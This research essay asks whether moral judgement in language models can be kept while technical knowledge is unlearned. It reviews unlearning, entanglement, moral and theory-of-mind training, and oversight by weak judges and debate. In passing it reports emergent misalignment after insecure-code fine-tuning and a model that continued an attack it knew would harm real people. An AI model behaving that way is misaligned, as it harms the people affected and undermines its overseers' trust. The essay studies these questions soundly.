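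Li and colleagues published results for CUT, a version that uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. To find the direction, they told the model it was a novice at, say, penetration testing, then an expert, and subtracted the second pattern of activity from the first. In a model with 7 billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy from 66 to 29 percent on the biology questions and from 43 to 25 percent on the hacking questions, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57. A model with 34 billion parameters lost about four points on MMLU. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm to general ability, a risk the companion's builder would have to take.

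### Damage close to the target

Neighbouring subjects can be seriously damaged even when the overall MMLU score is stable. In the 7-billion-parameter model, CUT preserved scores on college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered them on virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so the training did little to protect harmless virology knowledge. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but the method worked better without them. When the forget and retain sets were too similar, the model relearned the knowledge it was meant to lose.

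*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) measures this damage with harmless questions close to the forget set. After RMU was applied to biology, accuracy fell by about 1 percent on MMLU and 3 percent on its school and college biology sections, but by 51 percent on the nearby questions. Another method, used to remove hacking knowledge, lowered accuracy by 6 percent on MMLU and 59 percent on nearby questions.

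As with filtering, the damage seems to fade quickly with distance from the target. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves dangerous knowledge into separate experts, deletes them and finishes with a light round of RMU. After the method removed biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the fall in MMLU scores but made up only 15 percent of the questions. The average fall per question was therefore about 7 to 17 times as large in those subjects as in the rest, which lost at most 2.8 points. In one model tested, RMU alone did about the same damage to the ten subjects.

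RMU may damage neighbouring knowledge because it partly works by recognising a topic. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) cites evidence that much of its effect comes from noise the altered model adds when it detects a dangerous context, rather than from loss of the knowledge. Harmless virology looks much like dangerous virology, so it would set off the same noise. Suppose a builder used RMU to remove chemistry, and the man who cleans his bathroom with bleach and limescale remover then messaged the model. He might still get the warning about chlorine if the model's early layers treated his message as housework, but he might get gibberish if they treated it as chemistry. The builder could not tell which would happen without trying it.

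Removing a dangerous text can also damage a model's answers to harmless questions that share words with it. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, had a language model write harmless questions from keywords in the forget set. For example, a text explaining what to mix to make a bomb might yield a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. The researchers report that answers to 75 percent of these questions received the lowest possible rating, usually because they were incomplete or unintelligible, although the original models could answer the questions. The figure was 98.7 percent for questions on unrelated topics, but it is almost no guide to ordinary use, because a search program had selected questions that produced gibberish. Adding the failed questions to the retain set repaired some of the damage, but new failures appeared elsewhere.

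*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) reports a method that appears to do much less damage to other skills. The method, the better of those tested, checks whether the model's internal activity falls in a region typical of, say, school mathematics or Python programming questions, and if so replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid. This lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80 percent and, in most cases, lowered performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10 percent. That fits the finding that formal and social reasoning rely on mostly different neurons. But because the method leaves the skill in the network, the result shows only that a model's activity can be used to identify which skill a question calls for. Showing that the skill can be deleted would be much harder.

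The companion's builder would have to remove several subjects. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of dangerous requests in six sciences, includes two models on which RMU had been used to remove knowledge of several technical subjects. The models became slightly safer, mainly because they got worse at biology, and their general science scores also fell. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers remove subjects one after another, each removal starts from a model already damaged by the previous ones.

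### Measuring entanglement

The usual explanation for this damage is entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or parameters. *TOFU* (2024) illustrates this with models that learned facts about invented authors and were then trained to forget some of those authors. During forgetting, one model lost facts about the other invented authors fastest and facts about real authors more slowly.

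Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score for entanglement. They run the forget and retain examples through the original model and record the list of numbers near the end of the network for each one. Each example becomes a point in space, so each set becomes a cloud of points. The score is

(spread of the forget cloud + spread of the retain cloud) / separation of the two centres

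The spread of a cloud is the average squared distance of its points from its own centre. The separation is the average squared distance of the two centres from the centre of all the data. Suppose two clouds of the same size each have a spread of 4. If their centres are 2 units apart, each lies 1 unit from the middle, so the separation is 1 and the score is 8. If the centres are 8 units apart, the separation is 16 and the score is 0.5. A high score means the clouds overlap a lot.

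Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers. They chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high entanglement, and every unlearning method did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images did especially badly, probably because the model then also mislabels images in the retain set that are close to the forgotten ones. But the three forget sets contained different images, so some other difference between them may have made some harder to forget.

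Entanglement can also affect which facts in the forget set disappear. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) defines entanglement differently, as how strongly a fact connects to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily. After one method, which trained the models to predict the forget text badly, the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25. After another method, they were still the most likely to survive. If the first pattern held for chemistry, basic and widely connected facts, such as that bleach is dangerous, might be among the first to be lost. But the correlations are weak, and a developer could put such facts in the retain set.

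### The same text with different amounts of damage

To test whether entanglement itself causes damage, researchers need models that differ in entanglement but were trained on the same text. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six such models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7 percent of the text. They treated medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment as neighbouring subjects and put everything else in the retain set.

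The models differed in how much of their training used SGTM, the method that steers a chosen subject into a set-aside part of the network. One model did not use it, and the others used it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of their training. Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only for its side effect of pulling the representations of biology away from those of other subjects, and they did not delete the set-aside part. Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures confirmed this effect, with the biggest change between the 40 and 60 percent models.

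They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. *Weighted gradient ascent* makes the model worse at predicting biology articles, starting with the predictions it is most confident about, while continuing to train it on the retain set. *Weight divergence regularization* also trains the model on the retain set, but pushes the parameters as far as possible from their original values, so the model loses whatever that training does not maintain. The third method was RMU. The table compares the damage at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology articles.

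| Method | Damage to the retain set in the most entangled model, compared with the most separated ones | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result. For weight divergence regularization, the differences were small enough that the margins of error overlapped. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage to the models as weight divergence regularization, so even a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model with only 20 percent SGTM was also an exception to the pattern under RMU, doing about as well as the most separated ones. Only one model was trained at each level, so this exception could be chance.

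Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM changes how a model trains and may have altered other properties that make unlearning easier. Still, all six models had the same design and were trained on the same articles, so neither the text nor the unlearning method can explain the differences. Entanglement therefore seems to depend partly on how developers train a model, not only on how closely two subjects are related in the world. If removing biology from an ordinary model harms its understanding of people, that doesn't prove that understanding people requires biology. The two may share parts of the network only because nothing in the training kept them apart.

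This is more useful to developers who can train a model from scratch, because they could keep technical subjects separate from the start and delete them later. Developers who adapt an existing model have to work with whatever entanglement its original training produced.

### Keeping one domain and forgetting the rest

A builder could list what the companion should keep instead of everything it should forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exclusive Unlearning*, separately for medicine and mathematics. They have the model generate varied text, then train it to give every possible next word nearly the same probability on that text. At the same time, they train it normally on examples from the domain it should keep. The two kinds of training compete, and text far from the retained examples turns into gibberish, which the system replaces with a fixed refusal.

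In the medical experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters kept most of its medical knowledge but did much worse on general tests. Its average on four medical tests fell from 51 to 48 percent, and another language model rated its answers to real patients' questions about as highly as those of a model fine-tuned on the same data without any forgetting. Disguised harmful requests succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent before.

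| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 50% | 77% | 64% |
| Continuing everyday scenes | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| Easy school science | 25% | 76% | 48% |
| MMLU | 25% | 44% | 23% |
| School arithmetic | About 0% | 71% | 0.4% |

This is the closest published recipe for building the companion. The method wiped out the model's arithmetic, so it can remove a technical skill almost completely. But it also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in physical common sense and about 70 percent in everyday scenes, and the companion needs both. The companion's retain set would contain far more everyday life than a medical one does, which would probably protect these abilities better, but no one has reported trying it.

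Some questions outside medicine, including how to comfort a friend whose dog had just died, survived because the model represented them close to medical ones. This hints slightly that care for people in distress may stay with medical knowledge when other knowledge is removed. The evidence is weak because the test for survival checked only that the model's output had not become nearly random. Sasaki and colleagues did not report whether the advice was any good, and a question about nuclear fusion also survived.

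Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether the method needs to start from the broad model. They trained a randomly initialised network, with the same design as one of their smaller models, on 40,000 of the medical examples and nothing else. It could not produce basic language, and one of its answers was just the word "the" repeated. They conclude that the method has to start from a pretrained model, which is true for a retain set of this size. But this does not show that a model needs broad subject knowledge to be competent in one domain, because 40,000 short exchanges are too little text to learn English from, whatever their subject. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens. A fair test of developmental separability would give the narrow model as much text as the broad one.

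### What happens to values

Barez and colleagues argue that removing knowledge cannot reliably change a model's alignment with human values, because that alignment is a product of the model's broader knowledge and abilities. A single fact may have a fairly definite location in a network, but an ability arises from many pieces of knowledge in combination, often across subjects. On this view, a developer cannot make a callous model kind by deleting facts, because no particular set of facts makes it callous.

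They argue this without testing it, but attempts to remove bad conduct directly give it some support. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes removing deception from open models. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples reversed the removal. Models can often recover unlearned knowledge after a little further training, too.

The companion's builder has the opposite worry, that removing knowledge will damage good values by accident. The argument by Barez and colleagues does not imply that it will. An ability that draws on many subjects might be hard to change on purpose because it does not depend heavily on any one of them. In that case, it could survive the loss of chemistry quite well. The danger would grow as the builder removed more subjects.

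Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge could leave a model unable to recognise the harm it is supposed to avoid. A model that has lost its detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice one in a program it is writing, even if its values are unchanged.

The strictest definition of unlearning would make the problem worse. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term only when the result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forgotten data. Unlearning would then remove every ability the model gained from that data, unless the remaining data would have taught the same ability. For example, a model that became better at mathematics by learning from another company's worked solutions without permission would keep that benefit if it only stopped reproducing the solutions. By this standard, lowering a WMDP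 score counts only as suppression.

The definition makes the companion's functional separability depend on its developmental separability, because a perfectly unlearned model would behave like one that had never read the technical text. If the model learned some of its reasoning from that text, and could not have learned it from anything else in its training, perfect unlearning would remove that reasoning too. The companion's builder has no reason to want this, because the builder only wants a model that cannot help with an attack. A company that must delete stolen data, by contrast, owes somebody a model without that data's influence. For the builder, an imperfect method that removes the chemistry but leaves the reasoning learned from it is better than a perfect one.

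It is still unknown whether any method does this for moral reasoning. A limited search found no study that tested moral or social reasoning before and after unlearning. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report that results depend on how researchers define the target, which text they retain and how they test for recovery. Many studies, including *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and *ICCU*, still judge side effects mainly by MMLU, whose total score would hardly change with a loss of moral judgement.

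The closest evidence comes from tests of everyday common sense. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, models that had lost knowledge of one dangerous subject kept more than 91 percent of their original scores on a test of continuing everyday scenes. A single, targeted removal is therefore unlikely to cause a general collapse in understanding people. The greater risk is to questions that involve both family life and the removed subject, and the standard tests contain few of those.

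## Training moral and social judgement directly

A builder could also train moral and social skill directly, instead of removing everything else from a model and hoping that this skill survives. The main experiments show how much a model gains from such training and how much its results depend on what it could already do. They all started from pretrained models, so they can't show whether judgement develops without training on a broad range of text.

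### Delphi and its moral textbook

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that takes a short description of an act and replies with a moral verdict such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, as they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi agreed with the human label on 92.8 percent of the judgements kept out of the training data.

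In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compare this with 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4. They conclude that general models need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi had trained on the same types of question and answer as the test used. When GPT-3's prompt included up to 30 solved examples, its accuracy rose to 82.8 percent. So few examples can hardly have taught it right from wrong, and they probably just showed it how to use the answer labels. Delphi itself reached 86.9 percent after training on 0.1 percent of the data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. Most of what the test measures therefore seems to have been in the base model already.

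That base model was UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues chose it because moral judgement often depends on how the world works. Their example is whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

Some of their comparisons measure what moral training adds to common sense. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from each part of the ETHICS benchmark, Delphi did better than both UNICORN and plain T5. These comparisons don't isolate what common sense contributes, which would require comparing Delphi with a plain T5 given the full moral training. In another experiment, a large T5 model made a better base than a small one, so general ability did help.

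A few of Delphi's replies seem to combine moral judgement with knowledge of chemistry. Jiang and colleagues report that it called mixing bleach with ammonia "dangerous", mixing them at home to produce chloramine, a poisonous gas, "bad", and mixing them in a laboratory "expected". But the act that mattered was singled out in each question, and the companion's users often won't single it out themselves.

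The public demo soon exposed Delphi's weaknesses. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts from it, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

Jiang and colleagues tested for bias more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall rate to 0.2 percent. Delphi's original answers probably reflected, in part, how people are treated rather than what rights they should have. Its knowledge of customs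 was also patchy. It correctly classed a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India.

Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make, on questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It may have combined a good association with jobs and a bad one with killing without weighing them against each other. The researchers built a hybrid version that splits an act into parts, judges each part separately and checks the results against ten written moral principles. The hybrid version was 3.7 points more accurate on such questions but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary ones.

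*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that issues moral verdicts inevitably reinforces norms, even if its makers intend it only to predict opinions. The accuracy figures measure how well a model predicts opinions, which is different from how well it judges. The people whose judgements trained Delphi were mostly educated white Americans, and GPT-4 was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, whether or not it was right.

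Researchers later used Delphi in other systems, for example to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. The general models that give moral advice today had much broader training.

### Detecting moral content

Small specialised models can still beat much larger general ones at recognising moral content in text. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small BERT-family model, to recognise five moral concerns in posts from Twitter and Reddit. They compared it with five general models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they prompted with instructions but did not fine-tune.

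Their main measure, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are moral, with recall, the share of moral posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the scores for detecting any moral content. The last row is calculated from the published error rates, which imply that 56.7 percent of the Reddit posts and about 79 percent of the Twitter posts had a moral label.

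| Method | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Small classifier, trained on other data | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Best general model | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Flagging every post without reading it | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The small classifier has an advantage, but on Reddit it disappears when the training data come from elsewhere. The same happens with specific concerns. For loyalty on Reddit, the classifier scored 0.54 after training on the same dataset and 0.39 after training on other data, while the best general model scored 0.40. Much of what the classifier learned was therefore how a particular group of annotators applied the labels. A post also counted as moral if even one annotator thought so, and a general model would be unlikely to adopt such a broad standard by itself. The measure can also be misleading, since a rule that ignores the text (last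 row) does about as well on Twitter as the best general model.

Detection is the easiest part of moral competence, because the moral concern is explicit in the wording of many posts. One of the study's examples of care is about heartbreak at seeing children taken from their families. A classifier can label it from a few emotional words, without assessing whether the report is true, what else is at stake or what anyone should do. This fits the evidence that networks form directions for moral concepts early in pretraining. A classifier might correctly label the message from the man who mixes bleach with limescale remover as a dispute about fairness between flatmates, but that label would not help either of them.

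### Theory of mind without visible reasoning

Training on theory of mind is a better way to study how much ability a model needs beforehand, because the answers are easy to check and researchers can start with models of different sizes. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions about stories in which people move objects between containers and leave rooms. An example of a first-order question is "Where does Mia think the keys are?", and a fourth-order example is "Where does Mia think Tom thinks Ann thinks Ben thinks the keys are?"

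In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning. A response gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. It also gained 1 point if its reasoning and answer were in the required places and lost 1 if they were not. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data.

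| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

GPT-4o scored 46 percent, while a far smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored nearly twice as high. The test therefore probably doesn't measure social understanding.

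The models' written reasoning suggests otherwise. During reinforcement learning, the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote much shorter responses, which Lu and colleagues call *reasoning collapse*. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 88 percent while its accuracy on a related test rose from 41 to 79 percent. In one published example, the smallest model copied the placeholder words from its instructions into the space for its reasoning, then gave an answer.

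The long-text 7-billion model continued to write out who had seen what. To check whether this reasoning contained useful information, the researchers removed its concluding sentence and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the same questions rose from 31 to 77 percent. With the 3-billion model's reasoning, it rose to 56 percent, so that model's reasoning had not collapsed completely. GPT-4.1 also rated the 3-billion model's reasoning as better than before training, though worse than the larger model's.

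A model can also track beliefs internally without writing anything down, so short responses don't prove that it has found a shortcut. The fine-tuned models' high scores are compatible with either explanation. But computer programs generated many of the stories from templates, and a model could answer many of the questions by finding which of the named people left the room first and saying where the object was at that moment. When Lu and colleagues used stories retold in natural prose, the trained models' accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. At least part of what the models had learned was therefore tied to the form of the stories, and that part would be little use to someone who asks the companion why her sister has stopped calling.

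### Broader social training

*ZenGen* (2026) describes an attempt to train a wider range of social skills. The developers tested a model, looked for what its mistakes had in common, and had stronger models write new questions that required the missing skill. They then trained the model and repeated the process. They repaired or discarded questions that the model could answer without reading the story, which removes some shortcuts. In the last stage, another model scored the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, it checked whether the reasoning used only what a character could have known.

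The developers applied this to four Qwen models. The table shows scores before and after the full training. The five tests in the average include EmoBench, the emotion test, and SoMBench, the team's own test, which also covers negotiation, deception, power and social norms.

| Model | Average of five social tests | EmoBench | SoMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 64.9 → 72.6 | 54.5 → 70.1 | 49.2 → 52.5 |
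| Qwen3, 14 billion | 69.2 → 74.0 | 62.1 → 74.3 | 52.7 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 70.3 → 76.3 | 63.5 → 78.1 | 52.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 75.5 → 79.8 | 69.8 → 80.0 | 62.6 → 67.5 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 78.4 | 74.4 | 68.7 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the untrained 32-billion-parameter one, so social training improved the average more than a fourfold increase in size did. Much of the gain came from EmoBench and from questions about nested beliefs. The gains on SoMBench were smaller, and the newer 27-billion-parameter model scored higher there before social training than the 32-billion-parameter model did after it. A good base model therefore seems to matter more for broad social judgement than for recognising emotions. This doesn't necessarily mean that technical knowledge helps, because the newer model may also have learned from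 better social data.

The norm questions come closest to moral judgement. The second stage of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on one group of them from 53 to 58 percent, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on negotiation from 64 to 62 percent. So training can improve one social skill while slightly harming another. Some practice questions followed the formats of existing tests without reusing their items, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the improvement.

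The same team built Actio, a system that helps models as they answer, without changing their parameters. For each question, it selects whether to supply a reasoning procedure, a record of who believes what, lessons from earlier cases or information about social norms. Performance improved in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test. A companion could use similar help when it lacks information about a family's customs, provided it can detect that they matter.

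### Whether good behaviour costs ability

All five tests in the ZenGen table are social, so they don't show whether the training harmed mathematics or coding. Developers also worry that training models to behave well will make them less capable, and they call this loss the *alignment tax*. If the tax were large and unavoidable, it would suggest that good conduct and general capability compete for the same parts of a network. If it were close to zero, developers could improve conduct without giving up ability.

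Lu and colleagues measured a similar loss from training models in social reasoning rather than safe behaviour. After reinforcement learning on theory of mind, the five models' scores on school arithmetic fell by between 0.3 and 2.8 points, with the largest falls in the two smallest models. After fine-tuning on the same 3,200 questions, the arithmetic scores dropped close to zero. Both methods improved theory of mind by similar amounts, so the loss depended on how the researchers trained the models and is weak evidence about whether social reasoning and arithmetic conflict.

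The fine-tuned models look a bit like the companion, since they score very well on theory of mind and fail at arithmetic. But they were trained on answers of a word or two, while arithmetic problems usually require several steps of working. They may have stopped writing out the steps but kept most of the underlying ability. Fine-tuning them on a few worked solutions would help settle this. If their arithmetic came back at once, a builder could not rely on the same method to remove dangerous skills.

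Measurements of the alignment tax are similarly ambiguous. A model trained to refuse dangerous chemistry questions may also refuse some harmless ones in an exam, which lowers its score even though it knows as much chemistry as before. Training can also raise scores without adding knowledge, by teaching a model to follow the exam's instructions. In Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse text prediction. In Yu and colleagues' steering experiments, modest changes to the moral values a model endorsed left its MMLU score largely intact. These results suggest that the tax need not be large, but they don't measure the tax from a full programme of safety training in a 2026 model.

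### How insecure code changed conduct

Training in a technical subject can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned safety-trained models on answers containing insecure code, meaning programs with flaws an attacker could exploit. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model designed for coding.

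In a control experiment, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so practice at programming cannot be the cause. A second control used insecure code presented as educational, and it did not have the effect either, so the flaws alone are not enough. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Showing students a security flaw helps them, but putting the same flaw into someone's program for no good reason is careless or malicious.

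*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the change to the erosion of earlier safety training. The control experiments rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which any narrow fine-tuning would have the same effect. But harmful examples might erode safety training more than harmless ones because they contradict it. Another possible explanation is that the model learns to write like a malicious person. In its pretraining text, people who sabotage programs may often be hostile in other ways, so training on examples of sabotage could make other hostile behaviour more likely too.

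These explanations lead to different predictions. If fine-tuning only erodes safety training, the altered model should behave roughly as it did before that training. If the model has instead learned a malicious character, it could behave considerably worse. Comparing the pretrained, safety-trained and fine-tuned versions of the same model would help distinguish the two explanations, although both processes could happen together.

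On either explanation, coding and conduct were not functionally separable under this kind of training, because examples from one domain changed behaviour in others. This does not show that good conduct depends on technical skill, because examples of secure code also train a model to program and did not change its conduct.

The experiment also provides no evidence that the models lost moral knowledge. A model may give a cruel answer and still recognise it as cruel, much as Claude Mythos 5 could often say that an attack would harm real people and then continue with it. Researchers could check by giving a model the ETHICS test and asking it to list the morally relevant features of new cases, both before and after fine-tuning it on insecure code. If it did equally well both times, the fine-tuning would have changed its conduct without damaging its moral knowledge.

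Leaving code out of the companion's training would remove this trigger, but examples of bad advice might have a similar effect. Suppose some of its training conversations show an adviser who takes the user's side whatever the user has done. The model might learn only to flatter people, or it might learn to be an adviser who doesn't care what happens to them. To tell which, the builder would also have to test how it treats a user who is about to hurt someone, because testing it on more conversations that invite flattery would not distinguish between the two.

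## What the evidence means for narrow aligned systems

A *narrow system* is a model that is able in some domains and unable in others. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, so removing any one of these would prevent most such disasters. On their account, a narrow system might be safer because leaving out whole subjects limits its intelligence. Builders could leave subjects out in several ways, and each depends on a different kind of separability.

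### A small moral judge

A builder could leave a capable system unchanged and add a judge, a small second model that checks each proposed action and blocks the bad ones. The judge would need moral competence without broad capability, so this design depends on developmental separability. A small judge needs little enough compute to run on every action, is too limited to do much harm itself, and has no task of its own to finish. When asked separately, Claude Mythos 5 often answered that its attack would harm real people, so a judge given only that question might have stopped it.

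In the best-known philosophical proposal for a moral machine, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017), software would supply the facts people need to live up to their own moral principles. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not know what her empty cup is made of or where the rubbish from a particular bin goes, so the software would find out and tell her which bin to use. A small judge would instead supply the moral criteria itself and lack many of the facts.

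Giubilini and Savulescu would also build in a few fixed filters, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that these would occasionally be wrong, as when stealing would save someone from starvation. A small judge could probably apply such filters in clear cases. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, some scholars want such advisers to prompt reflection instead of giving verdicts, which a judge that has to allow or block an action can't do.

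Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests how a moral judge might get its facts from other components. He expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, one of which could predict whether people would approve of an action and its results. It would learn this from news, fiction, court records and other accounts of how people react. Predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event, so, as Drexler points out, such a judge may catch a plan whose harmful result is already known but miss a side effect that nobody foresaw. If another component predicts that a cleaning mixture will give off poisonous gas, a judge that knows no chemistry can still object to poisoning a flatmate. But the complete system then includes a broad world model, which the judge relies on to list the consequences fully and honestly.

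Bengio and colleagues want an AI guard to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a more capable AI could evade it. They propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals. To check an action, it would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, bases it on the idea that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world should go. The design therefore separates knowledge from goals, as in the orthogonality thesis, and does not need moral judgement to be separable from world-modelling. It is still largely a plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on single-domain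 theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

### Weak judges of strong models

Requiring an equally capable guard may be too strict, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In *consultancy*, the stronger model argued for its answer and nobody replied. In *debate*, the stronger model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge's score was the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

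| Stronger model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself, without / with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
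| GPT-oss-120B / GPT-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, so a judge need not be able to do the task it is judging. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

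In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. That both conditions are needed for a critic to help is only a hypothesis, because there were just five pairings and the two that failed were also the less capable ones. If they are needed, a moral judge without technical knowledge would have trouble using a critic. It can't check a claim that a mixture produces chlorine, for example, so it has to take the claim on trust or ignore it. Elasky and colleagues also chose tasks with answers that a program could verify, and they leave open whether the result extends to questions that no program can settle, which include most moral questions.

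A weak judge may do better if the stronger models advising it resolve their disagreements first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This did 6.3 percent better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse with two stronger judges. The comparison used one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An agreed account is easier to follow, but it doesn't protect the judge from a mistake that both advisers make.

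Relying on a single adviser is riskier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which human judges made many of their errors because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A capable system that describes its own plan to a small judge could do the same. Elasky and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Engels and others of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Using a small judge is therefore easiest to defend where the judge fully understands what it reads. It could screen the companion's replies for cruelty, but it should not be the only check on a plan for running a chemical plant.

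### An assistant without technical subjects

The companion needs either developmental or functional separability, depending on how its builder makes it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest that a narrow model may lack dangerous abilities, be easier to understand and verify, and cost less to run because it carries less unneeded knowledge. People may also be less likely to lose control of narrow systems, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

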